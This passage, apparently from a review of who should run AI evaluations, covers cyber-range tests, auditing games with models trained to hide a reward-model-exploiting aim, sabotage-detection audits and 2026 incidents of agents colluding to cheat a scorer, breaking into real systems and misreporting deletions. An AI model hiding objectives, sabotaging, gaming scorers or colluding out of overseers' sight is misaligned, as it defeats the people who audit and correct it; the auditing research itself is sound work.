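GPT-6 Astra therefore defeated the government's hardest network every time it completed a run, but solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges. A developer with only the government's test would have found no upper limit on the model's ability, and one with only Irregular's would have had a less vivid picture of how much the model could do. Both models also did better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones. This could be chance if there were few challenges at each level, but it may also mean that difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for models. Someone should compare the difficulty labels with models' results before anyone treats a level as a safety threshold.

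Interpreting the results also requires someone who knows how the simulated network differs from a well-defended real one. Without that knowledge, the team can't tell whether success in the simulation meets a definition such as OpenAI's for "Critical", its highest cyber risk level. That level covers models that can attack hardened real-world systems without human help. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out this level for its upcoming Astra model, based on preliminary evaluations.

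### The setup error in Zero Energy

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 runs, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error had given it a head start, and no security team was defending the network.

Repeating the test could not have corrected the error, because the error was present in every run. If a model's chance of success on each run is p, its chance of succeeding 12 times in a row is p¹², which is below 5% unless p is at least about 0.78. The institute can therefore be fairly confident that the model would usually beat the network as it was set up, but the calculation doesn't apply to the network the institute meant to build.

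Errors like this are especially hard to notice on a network with no planned route. If the builders have planned a way in, they can compare it with the model's path and ask about any shortcut. In Zero Energy, the builders wanted the model to find a path nobody had planned, so a path opened by mistake could look like a real discovery. To tell the two apart, someone has to read the logs of successful runs and check whether the design was supposed to allow each step.

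Before the first run, a checker who did not build the network could log in with exactly the access the model will have, list everything they can reach, and compare the list with the written design. The people who built the network are not ideal for this job, because they know what they intended and may overlook what they actually did. The checker should also examine failed runs, because a broken tool or a missing permission can make a dangerous model look weak, and people are less likely to question a failure they expected than a surprising success.

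If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, its failures still suggest that the newer models are much more capable. People act on such results quickly. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. This is a good reason to finish checking before publication and to disclose any error that gets through prominently.

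### Grading and combining the roles

Graders need written rules as well as expertise. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the approach used by Scale AI, which sells red-teaming services. The company agrees on the scoring rules before testing starts, so that reviewers judge conversations consistently. Graders score how harmful the request is before they read the model's reply, because the reply could bias that score. For example, a dangerous reply could make an innocent question look malicious.

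Graders also score the conversation as a whole, since several answers that look harmless may together form a working tool. When the model is a coding agent, cyber experts judge whether what it built is dangerous. These rules come from the company's own practice, not an experiment, but they address real problems. Oathout and colleagues used a language model as the judge for 1,849 prompts. This may be the only affordable way to grade so many, but experts should still check a sample.

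A small evaluation team can give several roles to one person. A biologist might write the tasks and help define the threat, and an engineer might run the model and record the results. But the person running the sessions shouldn't also grade them, because graders should not know which participants had the model. The person who checks the setup also shouldn't be the one who built it.

The evidence for these roles varies, and most of it comes from problems found in individual studies rather than comparisons of teams with and without each role.

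| Role | Mistake it prevents | Evidence for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modeller | Testing an ability that would make little difference to a real attacker | Weak: a sound argument, but no comparison |
| Domain expert who writes tasks | Assuming that good written answers mean success in practice | Moderate: models helped much more in Zhang and colleagues' computer tasks than in Hong and colleagues' laboratory, but the studies differed in other ways |
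| Elicitation specialist | Mistaking poor use of a model for a weak model | Moderate: models alone often beat novices who used them, but no trial tested adding a specialist |
| Test subjects who match the threat | Measuring the danger from the wrong kind of attacker | Strong as logic; the few cells in Mouton and colleagues' exercise give only weak support |
| Statistician | Treating a trial that was too small as proof of safety | Strong: the laboratory trial had about a 36% chance of detecting doubled odds |
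| Graders from each relevant field | Approving a plan that is sound in one respect and hopeless in another | Moderate: biology and security experts ranked the same two plans in opposite orders |
| Graders who don't know who had the model | Letting expectations influence scores | Indirect: standard practice in medical trials, not tested in these studies |
| Builder of realistic cyber targets | Confusing success on an easy network with success on a hard one | Moderate: tests by two organisations put the limits of GPT-6 Astra in different places |
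| Independent checker of the setup | Crediting or blaming the model for an error in the test | One clear case, Zero Energy, but no comparison of checking methods |

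## Who finds hidden misalignment in an alignment audit

Alignment auditors may not know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is, whereas a team testing whether a model could help with a biological attack knows what it is looking for. Auditors also can't easily learn afterwards what they missed. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, nobody had a complete list of faults to check the results against. Researchers have therefore trained models to have a particular fault and asked people who weren't told what it was to find it. These auditing games, along with a few open-ended exercises and real incidents, provide some of the best evidence on who should carry out an audit.

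### A model with a planted aim

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that Anthropic held for four teams, using a model with a planted aim. The aim concerned reward models, which developers train to imitate human judgements and then use to score other models during training. A model with information about the errors in those scores might learn to get high scores instead of doing what people want.

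The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on more than 500,000 made-up documents about these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, and even new ones it had only just read about, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, not just 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim.

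The teams spent about a day looking for anything concerning. The organisers planned to then show them one odd behaviour, a habit of ending poems with lines about the poem itself, and ask what caused it. A correct answer had to attribute the habit to the supposed errors and list more than 90% of them. The times below stop when a team discovered that the model knew about the errors, because listing them was easy after that.

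| Team | Members | Access | Hours until discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 from Anthropic | Model weights, training data, interpretability tools | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 6 from Anthropic | Same as Team 1 | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | 4 from Anthropic | Model weights and training data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 from outside | Conversation with the model only | Never, in more than 14 | More than 70 |

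Teams 1 and 2 used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. One member of Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through almost 200 of the most active features. One feature responded to text about reward models' errors, which led directly to the planted documents. Team 2 first listed the model's odd habits, then looked for features that were active when those habits appeared.

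Team 3 wrote the beginnings of answers and had the model complete them. Some completions mentioned reward models and an Oxford study that the made-up documents cited as the source of the errors. Before the team could search the training data for those terms, it succeeded with another lead. The same invented person's name kept appearing in the data, an accident of how the researchers had generated the documents.

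Team 4 came close. When its members asked the model to rate its own sycophancy (its tendency to flatter or please), it gave itself an average of 8.5 out of 10. But they never found the cause and identified fewer than 15% of the related behaviours.

### Whether access or people made the difference

Team 4 was the only team without training data and the only one to fail, but this does not establish that auditors need the data. If one of the four teams was going to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a 25% chance that it would be Team 4. Team 4 also lacked the model's weights, was the only team from outside Anthropic, and had one day instead of two for the second part.

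Two details suggest that people or luck also mattered. Before the game, researcher Fabien Roger tried it on a prototype with the same access as Teams 1 and 2, and failed to find the aim in nine hours. Team 3 had the model's weights but never used them. It learned of the Oxford study through the model's text alone, and asking the model about that study would have revealed the errors. Marks and colleagues are therefore confident that the task was possible without the training data. Their impression is that, without the data, Team 4 had far too many explanations to consider. For instance, it could not rule out that someone had trained the model directly on each odd habit.

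Team 1's 90 minutes was the time of the quickest of ten people, which will usually be much shorter than a typical person's. Teams 1 and 2 began as a single team. A member in New York found the planted documents before most of his colleagues in California were awake, so the organisers split the team. He and anyone who had seen his solution became Team 1, and the rest became Team 2.

It is also unclear whether Team 1 needed its sparse autoencoder. Marks and colleagues later found the planted documents with an ordinary semantic search of the training data, using the same sentence. The sparse autoencoder worked in some cases where the search failed, such as when they started from an example of the odd behaviour instead of a description. Someone on an auditing team should search the training data if the team has it. An interpretability specialist may well be worth adding, but we can't tell from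 this game how much one would help.

Marks and colleagues warn against drawing confident conclusions about which techniques work best, because only four teams took part and they differed in size and background. The same caution applies to conclusions about which people make the best auditors. The game may also exaggerate the value of training data, because the planted documents openly described the model's aim. In a real model, an unintended aim might come from many small influences that no document mentions.

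Skill at questioning one model may not carry over to another. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same aim in a version of Meta's Llama 3.3. Two conversational techniques that had sometimes exposed the aim in the original almost never did so in the copy, but a sparse autoencoder revealed a feature that was active when the model exploited the errors. No teams took part, so it is unclear whether auditors would have noticed or understood this feature.

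To separate the effect of a team's access from the effect of who is on it, an organiser would need to test insiders and outsiders, each with and without the training data. Three teams of five for each combination would require 60 researchers. None of them could audit the same model again, because they would already know its hidden misalignment.

### AI auditors, alone and pooled

AI agents can play the same game many times because each run can start with no memory of the last. In 2025, Anthropic researchers built an agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions, it solved the game the four teams had played in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixated on an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

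If the runs were independent, at least one of four agents would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of ten 75% of the time. If the researchers pooled many more than four runs, either the agents kept making the same mistakes, as AI testers often do, or combining the findings sometimes discarded the right answer. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so both success rates may be too high.

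*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

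| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of three other ways to draw text from the model | 34.5–35.0% |
| One of those three, with an auxiliary model writing varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| A tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three techniques for drawing out text were useless until an auxiliary model wrote many different prompts for them and returned all the answers. Without that help, the agent never used the technique in two thirds of the runs that offered one. A human team might also benefit from giving one member the sole job of writing varied prompts, though nobody seems to have tested this.

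More evidence sometimes made the agent perform worse. With Petri's reports, it questioned the model about a third as often as without them, and in half of these runs it used its questions to test suspicions taken from the reports. Human testers have a similar problem when they see each other's findings too early.

Petri's reports did help with some behaviours. With the reports, the agent noticed in 41 of 64 runs that a model deferred too much to users, compared with 17 of 64 without them. It noticed a strong concern with animal welfare in 37 runs with the reports and 60 without them. If the runs were independent, a pair with one run of each kind would find an average of 1.71 of these two behaviours, compared with 1.46 for two runs without the reports and 1.69 for two with them. The last figure is probably too high, because every run on a given model drew on the same reports. Sheshadri and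 colleagues chose these two behaviours to illustrate the contrast, so the advantage of a mixed pair may be smaller for the other 12.

Which tools worked best also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. An auxiliary model helped most when they had planted the behaviour through documents that described it. When they had used example conversations instead, and the stronger of two methods for teaching the model not to confess, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these test models a model with real hidden misalignment would resemble, so auditors should probably not rely on a single technique.

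### What a human reader added

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic performs before it releases a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two harmless models for comparison. They did not train the saboteurs to hide their actions. Petri then produced about 2,100 transcripts of its interactions with each model, starting from about 700 instructions.

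Petri's overall reports and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to examine the results and classified all five models correctly. Random guessing would have a 1 in 32 chance of doing that. Bowman put the probability that a model was trying to harm the company above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models.

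The automated audit had already picked up the evidence Bowman needed. Petri's scores and summaries for individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the overall report left much of it out and the averages hid it. All five models, including the harmless ones, misbehaved in many unrelated ways, which made it hard to tell which ones were sabotaging.

Suppose that 20 of a model's 2,100 transcripts show sabotage and score 9 out of 10 for bad behaviour, while the other 2,080 score 2 on average. The model's overall average is

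(20 × 9 + 2,080 × 2) / 2,100 = 2.07

A harmless model that scores 2.00 looks almost the same. But if few other transcripts score as high as 9, anyone who reads the highest-scoring ones will soon find the sabotage. Bowman did roughly this, and scores for bizarre behaviour turned out to be a particularly good guide to which transcripts to read.

Some of this benefit might not require a person. An automated report could list the worst transcripts beside the averages, or compare them across models. Treutlein and colleagues also note that the averages would have exposed all three saboteurs if the harmless models had behaved as well as the models Anthropic releases. Sabotage that looked like honest mistakes would have been much harder for Petri or a person to detect.

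Only one person took part, and he had unusual experience with such audits, so the result shows that a human reader can make a large difference, but not which readers would. Testing this would take little work because the transcripts already exist. Anthropic could relabel the models and give the transcripts to ten experienced auditors and ten people new to the work. At two hours each, they would spend 40 hours in total, less than Team 4 spent on the auditing game. Recording which transcripts each person opened would show whether the experienced auditors were better at choosing what to read or at recognising sabotage.

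### Twenty researchers with no fixed target

Players of an auditing game know that somebody may have planted a fault. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead studied AI agents that nobody had deliberately corrupted. Twenty AI researchers from one laboratory and its collaborators volunteered and spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail in any way they could. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and had email accounts, a chat server, stored files and control of their own virtual computers.

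The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches, and the paper describes 11 cases in detail. One agent refused to reveal a social security number mentioned in an email, but disclosed it when asked for the whole email. Another gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. The same agent also agreed, in a separate case, to keep a secret for someone who was not its owner, and then wiped its email setup to protect the secret. It reported that it had deleted the secret, but the message was still on the mail provider's server.

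Most of these failures look more like confusion about whom to obey than hidden aims, but no developer intended the behavior. They also show why some audits need several people playing different roles. Testing whether an agent will betray its owner to a stranger requires one person to act as the owner and another as the stranger. A person testing a chatbot alone could easily miss this whole category of failure.

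Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, not to measure how common they are. They had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether lawyers or office managers would have found different failures. In the first three cases, the same two researchers were the strangers who led the agents astray. A few people may have made most of the discoveries, as in some public contests, or these cases may have been the best ones to write up. With a log of everyone's attempts, we could tell which explanation is right.

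### Failures found while testing something else

Several of the most serious alignment failures of 2026 were discovered during tests of hacking ability. In July, OpenAI was testing how well agents could exploit flaws in software. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that should have been isolated from each other began exchanging messages about how to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents took part, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how the test was scored.

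Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They learned that some agents had risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This would have been hard to notice from any single agent's results. They could see it because they had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents, as well as about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

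Three people could not read all this themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Returning to OpenAI was also important. The investigators had planned to stay only two days, and at first they thought "PHASEONE", a word in the messages, referred to a stage of the project. On their third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned work to hundreds of others. OpenAI also gave them a more complete set of transcripts on that visit, after they had pointed out gaps. According to the news site The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

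The scorer in OpenAI's test checked whether an agent had obtained a particular piece of data. The test was not designed to detect collusion between agents, and its scores don't show whether any occurred. METR did not examine OpenAI's investigation, so we can't tell from its report whether another OpenAI team was supposed to watch for collusion.

Anthropic had a similar experience. After an AI-driven search of roughly 141,000 transcripts from cyber evaluations, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Anthropic later reported that the search had missed some transcripts, which staff noticed in August while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts included a fourth incident, from January. METR's involvement therefore helped uncover a failure while Anthropic was still preparing the material.

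AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, also found an alignment failure during a cyber test. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The project's developer, who was not part of the test, refused the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new" and searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour. AISI already had methods for planned alignment tests, which *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) had presented in April. An organisation's alignment team will therefore not necessarily be the one to find a new alignment failure.

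In its account of the incident, AISI could not yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. Asking a model may not settle such questions, because it could describe an attack as harmful in an interview and still carry it out during a task. An audit therefore also needs people who can build realistic situations and watch what the model does in them.

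None of these three tests was meant to measure the behaviour that turned out to matter most. An organiser should probably assign someone to read transcripts from capability tests for problems that the scores don't capture. If three transcripts in 141,000 contained an incident, a random sample of 1,000 would include at least one only about 2% of the time. AI systems therefore have to rank the transcripts first, and people can then read the most suspicious ones. Someone who did not set up the search should check that it covered every intended transcript.
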